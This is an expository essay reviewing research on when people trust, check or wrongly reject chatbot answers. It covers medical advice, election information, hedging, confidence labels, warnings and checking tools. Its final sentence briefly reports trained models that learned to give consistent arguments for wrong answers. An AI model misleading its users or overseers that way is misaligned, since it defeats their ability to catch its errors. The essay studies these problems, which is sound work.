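Most users are not told whether each answer is right. They form an opinion of a chatbot from the answers they can judge and apply it to those they can't. This works well with people, because one success on a hard problem is good evidence that someone can solve many easier ones. An accountant who has just sorted out a complicated inheritance can almost certainly add up a column of figures.

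Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict whether a model will answer a question correctly after learning whether it got another one right. They collected about 19,000 examples of these predictions, which followed consistent patterns but did not match the models' actual results well. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. This happened because people gave few difficult questions to weak models they had seen fail, but trusted stronger models with questions those models couldn't answer.

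*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) examined difficulty directly. Questions that people found easy were, on average, also easier for the models. But the study found no range of easy questions in which the models stopped making mistakes or people reliably caught them. Later models in the tested families also avoided fewer questions than early ones and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong. Both papers tested models that are now old, so their error rates no longer apply. The mismatch between what people find easy and what models get right may well have survived, since the generation of models that proved long-open theorems in 2026 also includes chatbots that got voter registration deadlines wrong.

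A chatbot's good record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A chatbot that gets 5% of its answers wrong will give 20 right answers in a row 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time but its user notices only one error in four, the user will see an error rate of 2.5%. More experience will not correct that figure, because the user keeps missing the same share of errors.

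### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Outside these experiments, people also decide what to ask, what to mention and which of several suggestions to take seriously. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

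Bean and colleagues gave three groups a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

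The people with chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Some of the loss came from what people told the chatbots. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened without information the model needed. In seven of these, the user supplied more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half the mistakes seemed to be the users' fault, but 30 conversations is a small sample for that conclusion.

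The chatbots still named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. In at least 31 of every 100 conversations, then, the chatbot named a relevant condition and the participant did not list it. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

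Participants here often passed over right answers, a failure called underreliance, whereas those in the film and puzzle experiments accepted wrong ones. Both failures are what one would expect from people who can't tell good suggestions from bad. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one mentioned that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back some symptoms to see whether the chatbot's suggestions would fit them.

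The chatbots also gave inconsistent answers, which would confuse anyone trying to learn when to trust them. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. According to The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had since retired the model in the study and that its current models were much better at answering health questions. That is plausible, but the models in the trial already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. Most of the shortfall arose in the exchange between the user and the model. A newer model could reduce it by asking better questions or stating the main concern more plainly. A higher score on a medical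 exam would be weak evidence that it does, because exam scores above 80% in the trial sometimes went with success rates below 20% among people using the same model.

The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone with a real headache can describe it in more detail than a script contains and has more reason to read the reply carefully, though pain and fear may make both harder.

### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

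A wrong date is even harder to judge by reading than a list of possible illnesses. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered common voter questions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the whole project covered 151,872 answers.

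Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the October results that NPR published on voting logistics, such as deadlines and places to vote. The chatbots gave wrong or outdated information in 13.9% of answers, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them might have learned of the mistake too late to register.

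The average covers large differences between chatbots. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. The researchers found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Users who concluded from one chatbot that AI answers such questions well could therefore be badly misled by another, and the wording of the answers would give them little warning.

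Companies disputed some of the findings. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit replied that the ordinary website gave comparable results (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In September, Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer can still be true, so that figure isn't comparable with the 13.9%.

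The test measured the chatbots' errors but not whether anyone believed them. Some voters will have checked the date with their election office. To learn how many, researchers would have to follow the people who asked the chatbots.

### How much people check in everyday use

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides some evidence of what users do after they get an answer. "Fluency" in the title means people's skill at using AI, not how smoothly a text reads. Anthropic used Claude to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 by whether each contained behaviours such as checking a fact or asking the model to explain its reasoning.

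In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations gave more instructions. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to evaluate what they got:

| Behaviour | Difference in conversations with artifacts |
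|---|---|
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning the model's reasoning | −3.1 points |

One possible reason is that finished-looking work discourages questions, as the reader account predicts. Anthropic offers two others. People may ask for artifacts when facts matter less, as in web page design, or they may check the result where the company can't see. Such outside checking seems especially likely for code. A programmer who runs a new script and watches it work has tested it more thoroughly than one who asks Claude whether it is correct, but only asking Claude would count as checking in this data.

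The figures are correlations, and the differences are small enough that either of those explanations could account for them. To test whether polish itself reduces checking, the company would have to give some users a finished document and others the same content as plain text. The sample also left out conversations with a single exchange, where people may check least.

Another of Anthropic's findings has a similar weakness. Users who refined their requests over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning as those who did not, and the company advises people to keep the conversation going. But careful people may have longer conversations anyway, and a longer conversation also gives users more chances to question the model.

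In a separate set of interviews, Anthropic asked 129 people from its online academy how they check Claude's work. They usually compared it with something outside the conversation, and their biggest obstacle was a lack of expertise in the subject. Many made checking a habit only after they had caught an error too late. These people had signed up for lessons in using AI, so they are probably more careful than most users.

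## When relying on an unchecked answer is reasonable

Checking every chatbot answer would use up much of the time the chatbot saves. On some subjects the AI is also more accurate than the person checking it, so they may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The case for sometimes relying on unchecked answers therefore needs evidence that people reject advice they should have taken, and a way to work out when a check is worth making.

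### Losing faith after seeing errors

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave participants eight facts about each of several business students, such as test scores and work experience. Participants and a statistical model each predicted how successful every student had been, as a percentile among classmates. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for a further ten students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

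Before choosing whether to bet on the model, some participants watched it make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Others saw only their own results, both sets of results, or neither. Those who had seen the model's results bet on it less often. Across the paper's five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance.

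People who watched the model in the first study were understandably disappointed. Fewer than one in five of its forecasts came within five percentiles of the true result, which would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10. But the participants' own forecasts would have earned only $1.38. People who had watched the model rated their confidence in it at 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

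The result held when Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast airline traffic, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when participants chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

This is good evidence of underreliance, but it may not apply to most chatbot use. Participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in themselves. Participants turned against the model after learning the true result of every forecast, but chatbot users seldom find out whether an answer was right.

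Feedback combined with payment worked better in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, where it made participants more selective. One likely reason is that they could solve the puzzles themselves, whereas participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment could not tell from a student's file which forecasts would be wrong. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose one forecaster for all ten students.

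### People who overrate themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice significantly less than the others and performed worse as a result.

Some participants also went through a tutorial that gave the right answers and explained their mistakes. It made their view of their own ability more accurate. According to the abstract, it also led people who had overrated themselves to rely on the AI more appropriately, but according to the introduction, that improvement was limited and not statistically significant.

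People who had underrated themselves did significantly worse after the tutorial. Gaole He and colleagues suggest that learning their true score made these people feel superior to the AI. Before the tutorial, underrating themselves had led them to take the AI's good advice.

### Overruling a better judge

In an experiment on lie detection, people with an accurate adviser made worse judgments than the adviser alone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level that participants believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that they were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for the rest, and they told participants which figure applied.

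| Accuracy of the AI | AUC of the AI's verdicts | AUC of participants' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The small gain in the second row could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which an algorithm detected lies with 69% accuracy. When people could adjust or overrule its verdicts, accuracy fell to chance level.

On a 100-point scale from lie to truth, participants moved the AI's "lie" verdicts 19 points towards truth on average, but its "truth" verdicts only 5 points towards lie. They also moved further from "lie" verdicts when the AI was more confident. Part of this increase is arithmetic, since a participant who always answers 50 will be further from a rating of 5 than from a rating of 45. But the same arithmetic applies to "truth" verdicts, where the gap between participants' ratings and the AI's did not change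 significantly with the AI's confidence.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. It can therefore be sensible to demand more evidence before making an accusation. But if everyone had only demanded the same amount of extra evidence, the AUC would not have fallen. Participants lost information that the verdicts contained.

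Their doubts would have been more justified outside the laboratory. Real lie-detection models range from about 60% to 90% accuracy and often do worse on new subjects, so a claim of 89% deserves suspicion. People may also treat advice differently when they have asked for it, as chatbot users nearly always have. In another study that Loconte and colleagues cite, people who chose to see an algorithm's predictions followed its accusations more often than people who saw the predictions automatically.

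People sometimes move towards an AI's answer when it contradicts their own. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. Participants then received an AI recommendation, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. They moved an average of 7 points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a strong opinion, and less when they had been unsure.

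Under Bayes' theorem, people should do the opposite if they know the adviser's reliability. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups (an invented figure) and its answer is "over 21". Someone who had put the chance of that at 50% should move to 80%, a change of 30 points, while someone who had put it at 5% should move only to about 17%. The participants may have differed in how reliable they thought the AI was, so no single Bayesian answer applies to all of them. Still, the pattern suggests that people make too little use of AI advice when they are unsure, which is when it should help them most. Kovach and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists who gave AI advice too little weight in their estimates.

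### When the AI knows more than its checker

An expert's check is usually more useful than a layperson's, but the AI may also outperform experts. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

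A physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would lower accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 36%. A more selective physician could help, but only by rarely overruling correct diagnoses. In 100 such cases, the system makes 17 mistakes. If the physician corrected 36% of them, or about six, wrongly overruling six of the 83 correct diagnoses would cancel the benefit.

The comparison somewhat favours the system. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, relays TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, while hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that Microsoft will next test how well the tool prioritises patients in an emergency department's waiting room.

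epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study, published in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1, now an old model, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. The summary still recommends using such models as a second opinion until trials have followed patients treated with their help.

A patient at home may not get 83% accuracy from a chatbot. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots were far worse at naming a relevant condition than the models were on their own. Anyone deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how accurate the answers are to questions like the one they typed.

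### What a check is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $d$ the chance that a check catches a wrong one, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of the check. The check saves $L$ only if the answer is wrong and the user notices, which happens with probability $(1-p)d$. Checking therefore pays when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L>c$$

Suppose that checking an answer takes 2 minutes and catches half of all errors, and that an uncaught error takes 100 minutes to fix. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a check saves an average of $0.05\times0.5\times100=2.5$ minutes, which is more than the 2 minutes it takes. At 99% accuracy it saves only half a minute, so the user does better to accept the answer unchecked. Checking saves time overall only when accuracy is below 96%, or below 99.6% if an uncaught error takes 1,000 minutes to fix.

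Someone who asks a chatbot for both a synonym and a drug dose should therefore treat the two answers differently, even if both are equally likely to be right. The rule also explains why experiments that give people mostly wrong advice are poor evidence of whether people check too little, because almost any check is worth the effort when nearly every answer is wrong.

The formula assumes that checking never harms a right answer. The studies of underreliance suggest otherwise. Let $f$ be the chance that a check leads the user to replace a right answer with a wrong one, at the same loss $L$. Checking then pays when

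$$(1-p)\,d\,L-p\,f\,L>c$$

At 95% accuracy in the example, checking is worthwhile only if $f$, the share of right answers the user spoils, is below about 0.5%, or one in 190. Even a check that took no time would do harm if it spoiled more than 2.6% of right answers, so a user who can spot some errors can still make an accurate system's results worse.

The best checks are quick and rarely miss an error or flag a correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Looking up a case takes a few minutes and would expose nearly every invented one without casting doubt on real ones. With so much at stake and such a quick check available, the lawyers should have looked up the cases even if the model had been right 99% of the time.

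### A signal for each answer

A user who has only a single accuracy figure must treat all similar answers alike. A signal that marks some answers as doubtful is much more useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, for an accuracy of 95%, and the costs are the same as before. Suppose also that a signal flags 200 answers, including 40 of the wrong ones.

| Answers checked | Errors among them | Errors caught | Minutes saved | Minutes spent | Net gain |
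|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 200 at random | 10 | 5 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| The 200 flagged | 40 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |

Checking only the flagged answers catches five fewer errors than checking everything, but more than triples the net time saved. The flagged answers are right 80% of the time, so a check saves 10 minutes on average. The other 800 are right 98.75% of the time, and checking them would take 1,600 minutes and save only 500.

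A flag this good has an AUC of about 0.82. On trivia, the confidence percentages stated by some recent models scored higher, while people judging answers by their explanations scored about 0.59. A user at that lower level who picked 200 answers to check would find about 19 errors. The net gain would be a little over 500 minutes, about the same as from checking everything, with a fifth of the work. Even a vague doubt about an answer can be worth following, as long as the user then checks the answer instead of simply rejecting it.

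### Why people catch fewer errors when errors are rare

The rule treats $d$ as fixed, but research on automation gives good reason to think that it falls as $p$ rises. People who monitor a system that almost always works tend to stop watching closely, which researchers call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links it to handling several tasks at once, when other work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. An office worker who asks a chatbot a question while writing a report is in much the same position.

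Checking answers less carefully can cancel the benefit of a small improvement in the AI, but not of a large one. This table's figures for the share of errors caught are invented.

| Accuracy of the AI | Share of errors the user catches | Errors accepted per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 25 |
| 96% | 30% | 28 |
| 99% | 0% | 10 |

Someone who switches from the 95% system to the 96% one accepts more errors, but if they switch to the 99% system, they accept fewer even if they catch none. Complacency is therefore a strong objection to relying on a person to catch a slightly better AI's mistakes, but a weaker one to using a much better AI.

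Complacent users would do better to skip routine checks and properly check the answers that matter most. If a tired user catches only 30% of errors and the AI is right 95% of the time, a two-minute check saves an average of 1.5 minutes, which is less time than it takes.

It also matters how much of a task people hand over. Research summarised in slides hosted by NASA found that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The problems are greater partly because people lose track of the situation. For example, a doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis without first examining the patient has nothing to compare it with, and may miss a symptom that doesn't fit.

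Years of heavy reliance on AI may weaken the skills needed to check its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI do their thinking can lose the ability and motivation to solve problems themselves, and become worse at judging how much to trust it. Checking may therefore be worthwhile as practice even when the rule, which is based only on the answer at hand, doesn't justify it.

### Unusual cases and shared errors

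An average can also hide the cases where the AI is least reliable. Suppose it gets 99% of 900 ordinary questions right, but only 79% of 100 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 97%, and with the times assumed earlier, a user who relies on that figure will check nothing. Checking only the unusual questions would catch about half of their 21 errors and save about 850 minutes overall.

To use this, people have to recognise an unusual case, and the AI's answer may not help them do so. For example, the collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest drains could have excellent average accuracy. Microsoft's result shows that an AI can do very well on rare diseases, so unusual cases are not always hard for the model. What matters is how much a case differs from those used to measure the AI's accuracy.

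Many people use the same few models, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that organisations using the same system can share its weaknesses. Suppose that 100 colleagues will act on one answer that is 99% likely to be right. If a two-minute check saves each of them half a minute on average, it isn't worth making for one person alone. But if one of them checks and tells the others, the same two minutes save 50 minutes in total. An employer can therefore have good reason to arrange a check that each employee, acting alone, would reasonably skip.

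## Whether stated uncertainty, warnings and checking tools help

Chatbots rarely indicate which of their answers users should doubt, though doing so would save users a lot of work. Designers have tried hedged wording, confidence labels, general warnings, buttons for checking answers and deliberate delays. Any of these can make people accept fewer wrong answers simply by making them accept fewer answers overall, so a fair test must also count the right answers that people reject.

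### What a hedge can tell a user

Suppose a chatbot begins some of its answers with "I'm not sure, but". By Bayes' theorem, as with ease of reading, the hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by

$$\frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}$$

If a chatbot hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a hedge triples the odds that an answer is wrong. If it hedges every answer, a hedge doesn't change those odds. A warning under every chat that the chatbot makes mistakes has the same limit. It may be news to users who thought chatbots were always right, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

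A signal that marks correct answers as doubtful can be worse than no signal. In an invented example, 80 of 100 answers to yes-or-no questions are right, and a signal marks 30 of the 100 as doubtful. One user reverses every marked answer, another looks each one up and always finds the truth, and both accept the rest.

| Signal | Errors among the 30 marked answers | Right in the end, picking the opposite | Right in the end, looking them up |
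|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 | 80 |
| Good | 18 | 86 | 98 |
| Random | 6 | 62 | 86 |
| Misleading | 2 | 54 | 82 |

The first user loses 18 right answers by obeying random marks and 26 by obeying misleading ones. The second user gains from every signal, though with the misleading one they look up 28 answers that were right already. The harm therefore depends on whether a doubtful answer leads people to check or just to disbelieve. (Even the second user could lose out in practice, if a missing mark made them less careful with the other 70 answers.)

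### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were right. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

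| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. The improvement in overall accuracy was significant for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones. The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis, so they are weaker evidence. Even with hedges, people who saw a wrong answer did much worse than people who had no AI.

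The hedges probably helped, even though they were random, partly because they made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25). The hedges probably also prompted people to look for better evidence. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

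The hedges might do harm in a more accurate system. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy on the AI's wrong answers by 8.4 points, but lowered it on right answers by about 3.7. If a share $p$ of the hedged answers is right, the average change in accuracy is

$$8.4\,(1-p)-3.7\,p$$

This is positive only if $p$ is below about 70%. If a system is right 95% of the time and hedges at random, each hedge would lower accuracy by about three points. The estimates in this formula are imprecise, and people might react differently to a system they know is accurate. Still, the calculation suggests that developers should keep hedges for answers with a substantial chance of being wrong, for example by matching the wording to the model's internal confidence.

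Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, studied how hedging affects users' beliefs when the AI is right. They asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. The response was hedged, plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). The AI was always right on the factual claims, but participants did not know this.

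| Tone of the response | Average move towards the AI's position | Moved away from the AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

(The paper prints 45.1% for the last figure, but its own counts give 17.5%.) These averages combine facts with opinions, so they don't show exactly how much hedging a true statement reduces its influence on readers. It probably reduces it somewhat, since people moved less towards hedged responses. They also rejected a good deal of correct information in general, judging 20% of the factual claims wrongly after reading responses that were all correct.

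Wu and colleagues found that plain responses persuaded people at least as well as emphatic ones, and that the model's responses contained no hedges by default. Just removing words like "undoubtedly" would therefore do little to reduce unearned trust.

### Confidence labels and percentages

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy on eight puzzles, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was mismatched on seven and moderate on the other five.

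The AI's suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched whether the suggestion was right, and by 2 points when the label misled. Misleading labels often stopped participants from correcting their mistakes. Participants who had started with a wrong answer usually switched to the AI's right answer when it was labelled high confidence, but most kept their wrong answer when it was labelled low confidence. Wrong suggestions labelled high confidence also did harm, though participants who had started with the right answer still usually kept it.

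Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a comparison of well-calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. But calibration is measured across many answers, and every participant saw a mixture of fitting and misleading labels. Excluding the moderate labels, only 8 of 15 fitted. The experiment shows how strongly people follow labels, but it doesn't measure how much a well-calibrated system would help. Even a well-calibrated system would get some of its high-confidence answers wrong. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so part of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles.

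Participants rated suggestions with fitting labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The level of confidence made a bigger difference, with ratings of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. A company that chose its labels by how much users liked them would therefore have a reason to overstate the AI's confidence.

Seeing an AI's confidence as a percentage can also change how confident people are in their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, and then another 40 alone. The AI's average confidence, 80.4%, was close to its actual accuracy of 80%.

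During the second round, participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. In the third round, without the AI, it moved back a little but remained closer than at the start. Their own accuracy averaged 64% and did not change significantly. A participant with that accuracy who started out well calibrated, at 64% confidence, would become 16 points overconfident by adopting the AI's 80%. Telling participants after each prediction whether they had been right reduced the shift toward the AI's confidence. The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the shift.

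This drift undermines a common proposal for combining human and machine judgment, which is to accept the answer of whichever is more confident. The method relies on the user's confidence reflecting what the user knows. If some of that confidence comes from the AI, the comparison is less likely to pick the better answer, even when the AI's percentages are accurate.

### Warnings about the chatbot in general

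Researchers in Germany tested a general disclaimer in a preregistered experiment with 508 adults. All read the same chat, in which a chatbot explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Those who read it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Many participants may not have taken the disclaimer in, since 55% failed a question about what they had been told, but excluding them did not change the result. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings than the disclaimer was.

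Everything in that chat was true, so the result suggests the disclaimer did not put people off correct information. It can't show whether the disclaimer would have protected them from false information.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people each rated 18 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to general questions. Six answers were genuine, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. For example, the genuine answer to a question about the sun's colour seen from space was white. The subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue", and the obvious one was neon green, with the claim that the colour was a secret of space agencies. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning was modelled on the one ChatGPT used at the time.

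| Type of answer | Accuracy rating without the warning (1–5) | Accuracy rating with the warning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered people's belief in false answers without lowering their belief in true ones, as a remedy should. It was the same for every answer, so it can't have shown them which ones were false. It may have prompted them to compare the answers with what they already knew, or to notice strange details. That would help them spot a neon green sun, but it would help much less with a wrong voter registration deadline, which looks like any other date.

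The warning's effect was also small. People recognised 32% of the subtle fabrications with the warning and 25% without it, and the warning did not stop them from liking or sharing false answers. Both experiments measured reactions in a single session, and people who have seen the same warning under every chat for a year may no longer read it.

### Buttons and searches for checking an answer

A check can give users evidence about a particular answer, which a general warning can't. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people, who each sent a chatbot one of several sample questions about health. Every reply contained misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. One group saw only a small warning icon, a second could press a button to check whether evidence supported the reply, a third had to press it, and a fourth had neither the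 icon nor the button.

McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it. That is better than a warning people ignore, but more than half still accepted or dismissed a health claim without making a check that was one click away. People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, so comparing them with the others may overstate the button's effect.

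Because every reply was false, the experiment also can't show whether checking helps people keep right answers. A button that cast doubt on every reply would have done very well. To rule out this effect, researchers would have to include true replies and count how many people rejected them after checking.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment on warm and neutral chatbots, 199 people each answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Eighty-two people consulted at least one website that was not an AI tool for every question, while 63 never did.

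Whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites to check. People were slightly more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they checked its wrong answers no more often than its right ones.

People who visited more websites did not give more right answers. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions with conflicting information online and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in search results when it was wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot sometimes said it was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Looking up a registration deadline on an official website should work much better. But searching can do harm when the results are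 poor. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

Asking another AI tool was associated with more correct answers overall, but the association was statistically significant only when the first chatbot was right. A second AI may therefore be better at reassuring people about correct answers than at exposing wrong ones, perhaps because different models can make the same mistake. These results are correlational because participants chose what to consult.

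Hedges and checking tools might work better together. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges led people to search more even though the hedges were unrelated to accuracy. If a chatbot hedged mainly its doubtful answers and linked to a reliable source beside each hedge, people would be more likely to check those answers. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Making people think first

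Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to interrupt users, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, or by making them wait. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to adopt them.

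*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three changes to the way GPT-4o's advice is presented. The 400 participants answered two reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, and the others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer left implicit so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

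All three designs could reduce overreliance, but generally at the cost of useful reliance:

- The disclaimer made people better at deciding when to rely on the AI, but only on the reasoning questions.
- Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it less than ordinary advice.
- Leaving the answer implicit made people better at sticking to their own right answers on both tasks, but took them significantly longer.

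Participants also tended to gain more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after choosing correctly. A design that makes people think harder can therefore make them more confident in a wrong decision.

Highlighting improbable words may have done little because an improbable word can reflect a choice of phrasing rather than doubt about a fact. Contradictions are a better sign of error because conflicting statements can't both be true. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and suggests that software could find and highlight them. Such software would miss wrong answers backed by consistent arguments, which the trained models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned to produce.

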